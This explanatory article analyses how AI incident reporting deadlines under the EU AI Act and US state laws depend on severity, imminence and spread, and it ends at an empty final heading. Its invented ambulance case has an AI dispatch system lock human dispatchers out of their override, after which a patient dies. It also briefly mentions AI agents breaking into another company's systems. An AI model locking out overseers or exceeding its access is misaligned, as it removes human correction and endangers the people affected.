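# How AI incident reporting deadlines depend on severity and imminent danger

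## What a tiered reporting deadline is

A tiered reporting deadline is a rule that gives a company less time to report an incident to the authorities when the harm is more severe or danger is imminent. Incidents that share a deadline form a tier. Regulators of medicines, nuclear plants and workplaces have used such rules for decades. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now written them into laws on artificial intelligence, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

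A hypothetical case shows how much reporting deadlines can differ. In January 2028, a European city's ambulance service installs an AI system, new to the market, that ranks emergency calls and sends out crews. The Californian company that sells the system also trained the large model inside it. On the night of Sunday 5 March, while following an instruction to clear a backlog, the system locks the human dispatchers out of the override they use to correct it. For forty minutes it sends crews according to its own ranking, and a man with chest pain dies waiting for an ambulance. At nine on Monday morning, the company's engineers read the logs and understand what happened.

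Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the company has 72 hours, until nine on Thursday. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, it has ten days, until 16 March, because a person died. If the man had survived with serious injuries, the limit would be fifteen days, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. California's statute, in the copy at the legal database Counsel Stack, allows fifteen days, until 21 March, whether he died or was seriously injured. If the engineers find the same fault in four other cities where the system is still running, another patient could die that afternoon. All three states would then require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. None of the state reporting clauses limits the duty to harm inside the state, so a death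 in Europe can start all of these periods.

### The parts of a reporting duty

The number of days in a reporting duty means little without the other four parts: who must report, what they must report, when the count starts and who receives the report.

EU law divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Here the Californian company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. The provider must report the incident, but the reporting period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of it.

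The state laws bind frontier developers and have no separate category for deployers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois counts the computing for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Both small and large frontier developers must report incidents, but the California penalty clause reproduced in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) applies only to large ones, at up to $1 million per violation. The ambulance service would have no duty to report under these laws, but it could still file a report, because all three states provide a channel for members of the public.

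The EU also distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model is a trained component that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A system is a product built around a model for a particular use, such as the dispatch software. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) defines as those that fall under Article 6 of the Act. A system can fall under Article 6 if Annex III lists its use, or if it is a safety component of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I.

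Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. According to Kodama and Chen, these are models used in the EU and trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover them, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) records a separate form for them. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets the number of days, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed; Meta declined. The company in the invented case provides both the model and the system, so one death triggers both EU reporting duties.

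The tenfold gap between the EU and US computing thresholds affects how many models each one covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) cites public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Both numbers have probably grown since.

What a company must report also varies, and a deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. The EU term, "serious incident", covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The state term, "critical safety incident", is much narrower and in most cases requires that someone has already been injured or killed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier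 AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold.

A deadline can shift by days depending on which event starts the clock. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for the date of the incident, the date it was detected and the date the company realised it was reportable. In the ambulance case, the man died on Sunday and the engineers understood why on Monday. If they had needed three weeks to connect his death with the ranking software, the choice of starting date would have mattered more than the choice between a ten-day and a fifteen-day limit.

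Only a first report is due at the deadline. Article 73 allows an incomplete report followed by a full one, and the three states let a developer amend its report after filing. Signatories of the EU code must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The recipient can change along with the tier. California's fifteen-day report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while the 24-hour warning goes to an authority suited to the danger, possibly the police. In Illinois the ordinary report goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and in New York it goes to a new state office. In the EU, reports usually go to the market surveillance authority, the national product safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The ambulance case is an exception because, since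 July 2026, the AI Office has supervised most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The company would report to that office, which would then inform the national authority.

### Severity, imminence and spread

Lawmakers shorten deadlines on three grounds. Severity is how serious the harm caused by an incident is. Imminence is how soon further harm will follow if nobody acts. Spread is how many people or countries the incident affects. The EU's ten-day tier for a death is based on severity. The American 24-hour rule is based on imminence, but the danger must also be one of death or serious physical injury. The EU's two-day tier for a "widespread infringement" is based on spread, since the term broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

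Severity and imminent danger go together in ordinary emergencies, but an incident can have one without the other. Suppose a trial version of the dispatch system, running in a single town, ranks one call wrongly and a woman dies. The town switches the system off that night, and the company deletes the only copy. The harm is as severe as harm to one person can be, but nobody else is in danger, so a regulator who hears about it on the ninth day has lost little chance to prevent another death.

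Suppose thieves copy the weights (the numerical parameters) of a model that can give expert help in building a biological weapon. No one has been hurt yet, but someone could be within hours. Signatories of the EU code would have five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, New York and Illinois, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so unless the theft meets another part of the definition, the developer does not have to report it to those states until someone is hurt.

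A problem can also be widespread without threatening anyone's life or being likely to worsen suddenly. For example, a recruitment system might mark older applicants down slightly in six countries. If that amounts to a widespread infringement, the provider has two days to report it, compared with ten days after a death.

The state laws use spread to help determine whether an incident must be reported, but it doesn't affect the deadline. Their definition of "catastrophic risk" sets a minimum for a single incident of more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses.

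### The laws and their dates of application

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026; practical effect from 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
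| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
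| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Some published comparisons disagree with these entries. CSIS gives Illinois a fifteen-day period, but the enacted text has 72 hours. CSIS also has SB 53 starting in January 2027, but Kodama and Chen were already advising laboratory staff on their duties under it in January 2026. The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that some of the law's other provisions start later than the reporting duty. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*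 (2026).

More state laws may follow. According to CSIS, a Massachusetts bill copies California's reporting periods, while a Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report. The United States has no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found only general rules that might cover an AI incident, such as the requirement that public companies disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that in October 2026 a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a reporting process and said that developers must disclose incidents "immediately". All three states have provisions that could let a developer follow a future federal scheme instead of the state's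 own rules, if the scheme is at least substantially equivalent.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date of the EU reporting duty for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the part that classifies systems as high-risk and sets most of the obligations for them, because technical standards and the national authorities were late. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products under Annex I. For machinery, the Commission must instead add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the machinery regulation, also by 2 August 2028.

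Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its start date. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, lists no exception for it, so the general date of 2 August 2026 holds. The duty formally applies already, but it very probably binds nobody yet, because it falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines what those are, has not started to apply. The amended Article 111 supports this reading, because it exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the postponed dates from nearly the whole Act, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. That exemption makes it hard to sustain the stricter reading, which is that the duty already binds providers because legislators postponed three sections by name and could have added Article 73.

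That exemption will continue after the postponement ends. It depends on the date when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale or into use in the EU. If the company in the invented case had launched its dispatch system in November 2027 and not changed the design, the death in March 2028 would probably have created no duty under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

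## Why deadlines are shorter for graver or more urgent incidents

An incident report is most useful while someone can still act on it. How long that is depends on the use. An emergency service needs the report within hours, while a statistician counting faults can wait a year. *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases* (Jajosky and Groseclose, 2004) makes the same point about disease surveillance in the United States, where timeliness varies with the disease and the intended use of the data. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports among the field's unsettled questions.

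### What the reports are for

California's legislature gave its reasons in sixteen findings at the start of the act, as shown in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy. According to one finding, timely reporting is essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and can respond when dangerous capabilities appear in a model. Other findings give less urgent purposes, such as monitoring the effects of AI after release. The findings don't explain why the ordinary deadline is 15 days or why the urgent one is 24 hours.

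The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, gives four aims for the EU reporting duty: to provide early warning of harmful patterns, make providers accountable, let authorities take timely corrective measures, and build public trust through transparency. Early warning and corrective measures depend on speed, while accountability and trust depend much more on whether the report is complete and accurate.

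Between them, legislators and researchers want incident reports for five purposes: emergency response, warning others, finding patterns, accountability and learning. Only the first two clearly require reports within hours.

Reports lose their value for emergency response sooner than for any other purpose. If the dispatch software from the ambulance case is still running in four other cities, each hour without a report puts more callers at risk. An emergency notice is no longer useful once every city has switched the software off.

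A warning to other companies loses its value quickly when their models share the fault. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safeguards, often works on many other models. A developer that has had no incident may therefore need the warning as much as one that has.

Patterns take longer to detect because an authority needs several reports in comparable form to see one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assessed ten incidents against eight criteria for alerting international authorities. In one incident, the chatbot Grok produced fake images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image on its own fell below the threshold for severe harm, and the incident met the criteria only when the assessors counted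 the images together. The harm was growing by the hour, so a pattern can be urgent too, but a shorter deadline for each event would not have helped because there was no rule for adding the events up.

Accountability can wait months or years if the evidence survives, but logs may be overwritten or engineers may patch the system before anyone has examined it. A duty to preserve evidence protects against this more directly than a short deadline does. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a technical way to preserve evidence, in which a company keeps tamper-evident records of an AI agent's actions and the human approvals behind them. A reporting duty may not need a short deadline to deter risk-taking either. Wei and Heim (2025),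 in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a 2023 study by Kesari in which mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took fewer risks once they had to report.

Learning is the slowest use of incident reports because it depends on knowing the cause. Much of it also comes from events that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They add that learning and accountability tend to require opposite designs, because people who expect a fine stop volunteering information. They also note that few reporting systems in older industries pursue both. A law that uses one report for all five purposes will have trouble setting a deadline that suits them all.

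### How fast the value falls

The clearest measurements of this decay come from infectious disease, where a late report means more infections. *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control* (Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues, 2015) used Dutch notification delays for six diseases, and the time each disease takes to pass from person to person, to calculate what share of onward infections had already happened when the health service heard of a case. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so the calculation gives the longest typical delay at which contact tracing could still control an outbreak.

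| Disease | Longest median delay from first symptoms to report |
|---|---|
| Shigellosis | 3 days |
| Whooping cough | 4.5 days |
| Measles | 5 days |
| Mumps | 8 days |
| Hepatitis A | 17 days |
| Hepatitis B | 42 days |

The spread from 3 to 42 days is a good argument for different deadlines, but the figures are based on the optimistic assumption that officials stop all transmission from the patient and the patient's contacts as soon as the report arrives. Under a stricter version of the test, the limit for hepatitis B drops from 42 days to one, and even immediate reporting is too slow for whooping cough.

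How much it helps to report a day sooner also depends on how late the reports already are. For measles and mumps, reporting one day sooner would have cut the share of infections already passed on by a patient's contacts by about 13%. For whooping cough, the reduction was only 0.7%, because the typical report arrived about six weeks after the first symptoms, when most of the spreading was over.

Dutch law sets reporting deadlines by disease. Doctors and laboratories must report a handful of diseases, including smallpox, polio and SARS, as soon as they suspect them. For most others, they have one working day to tell the local health service, which then has one, three or seven days to tell the national institute. Swaan, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017*, examined 144,066 notifications from before and after a reform in December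 2008. The reform cut the local service's limit for malaria and whooping cough from a month to seven days, and the median time for that step fell from one day to zero. The median was already far below the one-month limit, so the old limit hardly determined how quickly the service reported a typical case.

The reform also required both doctors and laboratories to notify, whereas previously only one or the other had to. The share of notifications made within one working day rose from 51% in 2008 to 82% in 2016–2017, although that limit had not changed. There was no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the rise. Even at the end of the period, the median time from first symptoms to a laboratory result was 23 days, far longer than the later reporting steps. A legal deadline cannot shorten that delay, because nobody yet knows there is anything to report.

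### What speed costs

Reporting quickly has drawbacks, so not every incident has a deadline as short as an hour. The most immediate drawback is that it distracts the people containing the incident, because the engineers who understand it best must also explain it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give this as their reason for allowing more time in most cases.

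Early reports are also less accurate. Sidhu and colleagues note that a company may be unable to say, when it first reports, how many users an incident harmed or whether the harm can be repaired. The European Commission accepts this in its draft guidance. If a company cannot tell within the two-day limit whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible, as the definition requires, it should send an initial report anyway.

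Deadlines can speed up reports, but they can also encourage companies to give a false discovery date. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 cybersecurity incidents that US companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. Outsiders cannot observe when a company discovered a breach, so Lin and She tracked share sales by insiders. Those sales jumped in the ten days before the official discovery date and then returned to normal, which suggests that some managers already knew. About 24% of the incidents showed this extra selling. Signs of a false date were more common in severe incidents and where the company faced a disclosure deadline, and the suspect companies tended to file near the end of the time allowed.

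The evidence is indirect and concerns public disclosures. California exempts its AI incident reports from the public records law, which reduces companies' motive to stall. Even so, the finding is a problem for tiered deadlines, because companies seem most likely to move the date for the incidents that most need a fast report.

Third, short deadlines add to the number of reports the authority must review, because a company with no time to investigate has good reason to report everything, as sponsors of drug trials have done. The Commission's draft guidance defends a narrow definition of a serious incident on the ground that authorities would otherwise receive information that calls for no action. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because over-inclusive criteria elsewhere have risked "drowning signal in noise". They cite an estimate that receiving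 and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies 72 hours to notify an authority of a personal data breach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend this to 96 hours and require notification only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* describes the purpose as reducing administrative work for companies and authorities. The EU's two data protection bodies supported both changes, according to Clifford Chance (2026). The plan was still a proposal in August 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*).

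### A simple model of the trade-off

A small calculation shows how these costs pull against the value of speed. It is an illustration only, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *t* be the number of days until the report, *h* the preventable harm that each day of delay adds, and *c* the cost of haste, which covers distracted staff, errors and the authority's time. Suppose the cost of haste shrinks as the company takes longer, so that a report on day *t* costs *c/t*. Then

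total cost = *h·t* + *c/t*

Waiting one more day adds *h* to the first term and subtracts roughly *c/t²* from the second. The total is lowest where those two amounts are equal, which gives a best deadline of *t* = √(*c/h*).

If *c* = 225, the best deadline is 15 days for a mild incident with *h* = 1 and one day for an urgent incident with *h* = 225. Because of the square root, multiplying the harm by 225 divides the deadline by only 15.

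| | Report on day 1 | Report on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild incident (*h* = 1) | 226 | 30 |
| Urgent incident (*h* = 225) | 450 | 3,390 |

Reporting the urgent incident on day 15 instead of day 1 adds 2,940 to the cost, while reporting the mild incident on day 1 instead of day 15 adds 196. Each mistake multiplies the incident's lowest possible cost by about 7.5, so under-classification costs fifteen times as much only because more is at stake in an urgent incident.

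This matters most when the company is unsure, for example when its engineers think an incident is probably mild but cannot rule out that it is urgent. Waiting loses 2,940 if the incident is urgent, and reporting at once loses 196 if it is mild, so the expected losses are equal when the chance of urgency is one in sixteen, or about 6%. At that threshold, there would be fifteen false alarms for each real emergency. Above it, the company should use the fast tier, even though most reports of such doubtful cases will be false alarms. An authority that treats false alarms as a failure by the company would push doubtful cases into the slow tier, where mistakes lead to larger losses.

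The daily harm *h* is the product of three things: the chance that harm recurs on a given day, how bad it would be, and how much of it the authority could prevent. Imminence raises the first and severity the second. Gomez and colleagues propose similar conditions for raising an alarm before anyone is hurt: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless somebody acts, and no single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the harm it causes.

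Past severity counts in this model only if it predicts future harm. If one woman has died and the company has deleted the only copy of the system, *h* is close to zero and the model would allow a slow report. A ten-day limit for every death makes sense if deaths usually come from faults that are still active somewhere, or if nobody can rule this out in the first week. It is also practical because a death is much easier to recognise than a risk.

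This simple model treats *c* as the same for both incidents, but haste may be more disruptive in an emergency, when the engineers have more to contain. If *c* rose in step with *h*, the best deadline would be the same for both. The argument for tiers therefore holds only where *h* rises faster than *c*, which is plausible for a short phone call to the police and less so for a technical report.

The model also assumes that someone at the authority can act. If nobody can, *h* is zero however many people are in danger, and a 24-hour deadline achieves nothing. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reports end up in a state agency with little power, society carries the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. An overwhelmed authority also struggles to act, because each unnecessary report delays the reading of all the others. The company that sends it is not harmed by the delay, so companies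 protecting themselves will send more reports than the model justifies.

Harm also doesn't always build up at a steady daily rate. In the Dutch figures, a day matters greatly early in some outbreaks and hardly at all later, and a computer attack that copies itself could behave the same way.

Finally, the model assumes that companies obey. In *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2016) modelled a regulator that audits companies and penalises those that fail to report a breach. The audits cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Even with optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, Laube and Böhme found that it may be difficult to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm. Penalties for lateness face the same difficulty, since a company that doesn't look for incidents is never late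 in reporting them.

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in software security. In 2008 Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a planner who chooses when a software flaw becomes public. According to *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on how software vendors benefit from paying outsiders to find flaws, the planner aims to make vendors produce a fix sooner without losing too much quality.

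### One short deadline for everything

Tiered deadlines require a company to classify each incident, usually within hours and with poor information. A law could avoid this by requiring a brief notice of every reportable incident within a day, with the full report to follow. EU cybersecurity law already comes close. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* sets out, the NIS2 Directive gives operators of essential and important services 24 hours for an early warning of any significant incident, 72 hours for a fuller notification and generally a month for the final report. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same first two deadlines for manufacturers of digital products.

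This design has several advantages. With only one tier, a company cannot put an incident in the wrong one. The authority judges urgency, and it may have seen similar reports from other companies. Companies also have less freedom to choose when to report. INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* describes a study of data breaches by Foerderer and Schuetz, who found that companies time their announcements strategically, most often when the breach is severe. They recommend cutting the 30-day deadline to three days.

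Suppose, using the invented numbers, that one reportable incident in sixteen is urgent. If companies sort their incidents perfectly between a one-day and a fifteen-day tier, the average loss is about 56. With the best single deadline for a full report, which is just under four days, the average loss is about 116. The tiers' advantage disappears if companies put about a third of the urgent incidents in the slow tier.

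A brief notice changes the result again, because it is easier to prepare in a hurry. If everyone files one within a day, the average cost is 15 plus the cost of haste. This is lower than the average cost of even perfectly sorted full reports once *c* falls below about 41, less than a fifth of its original value. A two-line email might well be that small a burden for the company, but this is much less certain for the authority, which has to read all of them.

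Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, argue that only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response from law enforcement or others. They think many events, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, could have longer deadlines so that companies can concentrate on repairs. They would reserve the simple notice for cases in which fast reporting would interfere with repairs. They do not measure the harm from late reporting or from interrupted repairs, and part of their argument supports the opposing view. They criticise the state definitions of a critical safety incident because companies often cannot tell whether an incident qualifies until they have more information, which reports are supposed to produce. Companies have the same difficulty deciding whether a danger is imminent.

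The case for a slower reporting tier is stronger because the proposal would also extend the law to many more incidents, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and security failures. A one-day notice is a light burden when it applies to a few deaths a year. If it applied to every surprising result inside a laboratory, the authority would receive a steady stream of two-line messages, and an official would have to read each one the same day to find the one that mattered. That official would be sorting the incidents with less information than the company has.

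On that reasoning, California's fifteen days are hard to justify. Most of its critical safety incidents involve death or injury, so there should be few of them. The state's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could write that in an afternoon, so most of the fifteen days can only be for deciding whether the incident qualifies. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for the same decision.

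## The European Union's tiers by type of harm

The EU also allows fifteen days for most incidents, but its limit is easier to defend than California's because it is only the maximum for a provider that is still investigating. Article 73 of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces with the July 2026 amendments, requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If its engineers confirm the link on day three, the report is due then.

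A death shortens the limit to ten days. It also triggers the duty sooner, because a provider must report as soon as it suspects its system was the cause. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. All three rules contain the word "immediately". The Commission's plain-language summary of the article uses that word only for deaths and widespread infringements, but the summary has no legal force.

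In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for deployers, who must immediately inform the provider when they identify a serious incident. It gives no figure for providers. If national authorities applied the 24-hour reading to providers too, every tier would in effect have a one-day deadline, starting when the provider concludes that its system probably caused the harm. The limits of two, ten and fifteen days would then only cap the time a provider could take to reach that conclusion.

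Paragraph 2 adds that the reporting period "shall take account of the severity of the serious incident". This sentence refers back to the fifteen-day period, which suggests that severity also matters within that tier, although it could merely introduce the shorter limits in the next two paragraphs. If severity does matter within the tier, a provider should report an injury that leaves someone in a coma sooner than a broken wrist, even though both have the same outer limit. The Commission doesn't discuss the sentence in its draft, so providers cannot tell how much sooner they should report the more severe injury.

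### The unfinished guidance

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, and companies could comment until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins said the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which was written after the Digital Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026, reports that the Commission had still not published the final guidance. It is therefore unclear which definitions survived the consultation, and the draft remains the best evidence of how the Commission understands the tiers.

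The draft is incomplete. Several lists end in bracketed dots, and one "For example" has no example after it. The Commission also postpones explaining how Article 73 fits with overlapping product safety laws, and has asked the public for examples on this point. One passage is out of date because it still includes machinery. The amended Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves machinery outside Article 73. Commission guidance doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could reject any of its definitions.

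### Serious harm in the fifteen-day tier

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms on the Act's list. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the malfunction. Indirect harm counts, such as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, but harm from users' unexpected mistakes does not.

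Most of these harms must be "serious" to count under the Act, which doesn't define the word. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic explainer written before the Act took effect, raises the problem of applying that threshold uniformly when the whole procedure depends on it.

The Commission adapted its definition of serious harm to health from guidance on medical devices. A stay in hospital qualifies, as does a temporary impairment of a bodily function or a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities. Because the tier covers everything from a night under observation to permanent brain damage, the sentence about severity in paragraph 2 can affect how soon an incident within it must be reported.

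Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The Commission adds that the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price, so a smaller loss can qualify if the property was cheap. A wrecked €300 bicycle could qualify, while €400,000 of damage to a €10 million warehouse would not, because the loss is only 4% of the price. Other factors include cultural significance and the effect on people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, the Commission uses criteria from a directive on environmental crime, which cover the area's prior condition and how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is.

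Unlike for other types of harm, the Act does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft would still require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity meets that test. But the Commission also illustrates indirect harm with a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person, who is then refused a loan. One refused loan is hardly large-scale, so the draft is inconsistent about whether a provider should report it.

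### What belongs in the two-day tier

The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), an EU law on protecting essential services. The term covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is needed to provide an essential service, so a single electricity substation can qualify.

The disruption must be serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of serious disruption are an imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, and disruption of social and economic activities. The last example could cover almost any long outage.

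The word "irreversible" narrows the tier much more. The Commission's examples are physical infrastructure that must be rebuilt, contamination of water, soil or air, and the permanent loss of patient data or civil registries. They also include the loss of a satellite and damage to a rail junction or substation that will take years to repair. A blackout that ends when engineers restart the network meets none of these descriptions, even if a whole country loses power for two days. A death or serious injury during the blackout could still bring the incident into another tier.

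The tier is wider in practice than its definition suggests. The Commission wants an initial report even from a provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent, so the tier covers any serious disruption for which permanent damage is still a real possibility.

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across borders. The Commission's examples of collective interests are public health, environmental protection and the functioning of democratic institutions. The breach can qualify in either of two ways:

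- It affects people in at least two member states other than the one where the breach began or where the company responsible is based.
- The same operator commits the same kind of breach at the same time in at least three member states.

The Act puts neither "and" nor "or" between these conditions, but they make most sense as alternatives.

In its draft, the Commission also requires the breach to be a serious incident. The Act is ambiguous on this point. Paragraph 3 mentions widespread infringements and serious incidents separately, which suggests that an infringement need not be an incident. However, the deadline it shortens is for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 covers only serious incidents. The Commission's reading is probably the better one. It excludes breaches that are only likely to cause harm, even if they are widespread infringements, because a serious incident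 requires one of the listed harms to have happened. The recruitment system that marks older applicants down slightly might also fall outside the two-day tier, because its effect on each person's rights may not be significant enough.

In Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents*, contributors to the consultation object that the Commission considers only single failures by single systems. They expect some of the most serious risks to come from interactions between AI systems, where many small events add up. The Act's definition has a similar weakness because it depends on identifying one operator or one unlawful act. If insurers' systems in five countries react to one another's prices until some customers cannot get cover, each provider may find nothing to report in its own system.

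### Why a damaged grid comes before a death

A provider has up to two days to report a destroyed substation, ten for a death and fifteen for an injury that leaves someone permanently disabled. Neither Article 73 nor the Commission's draft explains this order. Legislators may have considered how far the harm spreads, whether the danger continues, or how long it takes to establish the cause.

The two-day tier covers harms that tend to be widespread. Infrastructure failures usually affect many people at once, and a widespread infringement by definition crosses borders, so several national authorities may have to act together, which makes early notice more valuable. But the number of people killed doesn't change the deadline for deaths, which is ten days for one death or forty. Forty deaths in one country would stay in that tier unless critical infrastructure was involved. If the deaths occurred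 across several countries and the provider had broken EU law, they might count as a widespread infringement and fall under the two-day limit, since public health is a collective interest.

The Commission gives an imminent threat to life as an example of serious disruption, which supports the view that the two-day tier is meant for continuing danger. A power cut, for instance, endangers people on ventilators for as long as it lasts. But the disruption must also be irreversible, which counts against this explanation. A report cannot restore a substation that will take two years to replace, and fast help may matter most in an outage that engineers can still reverse. An early report could protect other networks running the same software, but a warning about software that has killed a patient would help other hospitals just as much. Article 73 also gives authorities the same seven days to take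 appropriate measures after every notification. If legislators had designed the two-day tier for emergencies, they would probably have given the authorities less time as well.

Deaths may have a longer reporting deadline than outages because the cause of a death can take longer to establish. Grid operators know within minutes that the power is off, and their control logs may soon show why. A patient who dies after a low triage score might have died anyway, and doctors may need a post-mortem examination to find out.

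This explanation fails for widespread infringements. To show that a benefits system discriminates, someone has to compare thousands of decisions and then assess them against the law. That may be the slowest investigation of all, yet the provider has only two days. The explanation still fails if the two days begin only when somebody becomes aware of the infringement, after most of the analysis is complete. Awareness could then come equally late for deaths, and providers would not need eight more days to report them.

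None of these three explanations accounts for the different deadlines for death and injury. Whether a triage fault kills a patient or disables one is often a matter of chance. The danger to the next patient is the same either way, and the cause is no easier to find after a death. Legislators seem simply to have ranked death as the graver harm.

The EU most likely copied the order of these tiers from its medical device rules, which use similar numbers. The best justification for the two-day tier is how widely the harm spreads, and for the ten-day tier, how severe it is, but the combination leaves a gap. If a fault put 200 people in one city into intensive care without killing anyone, the provider would normally have up to fifteen days to report it. Only the duty to report immediately and the vague sentence about severity would require the provider to report sooner.

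### Three cases

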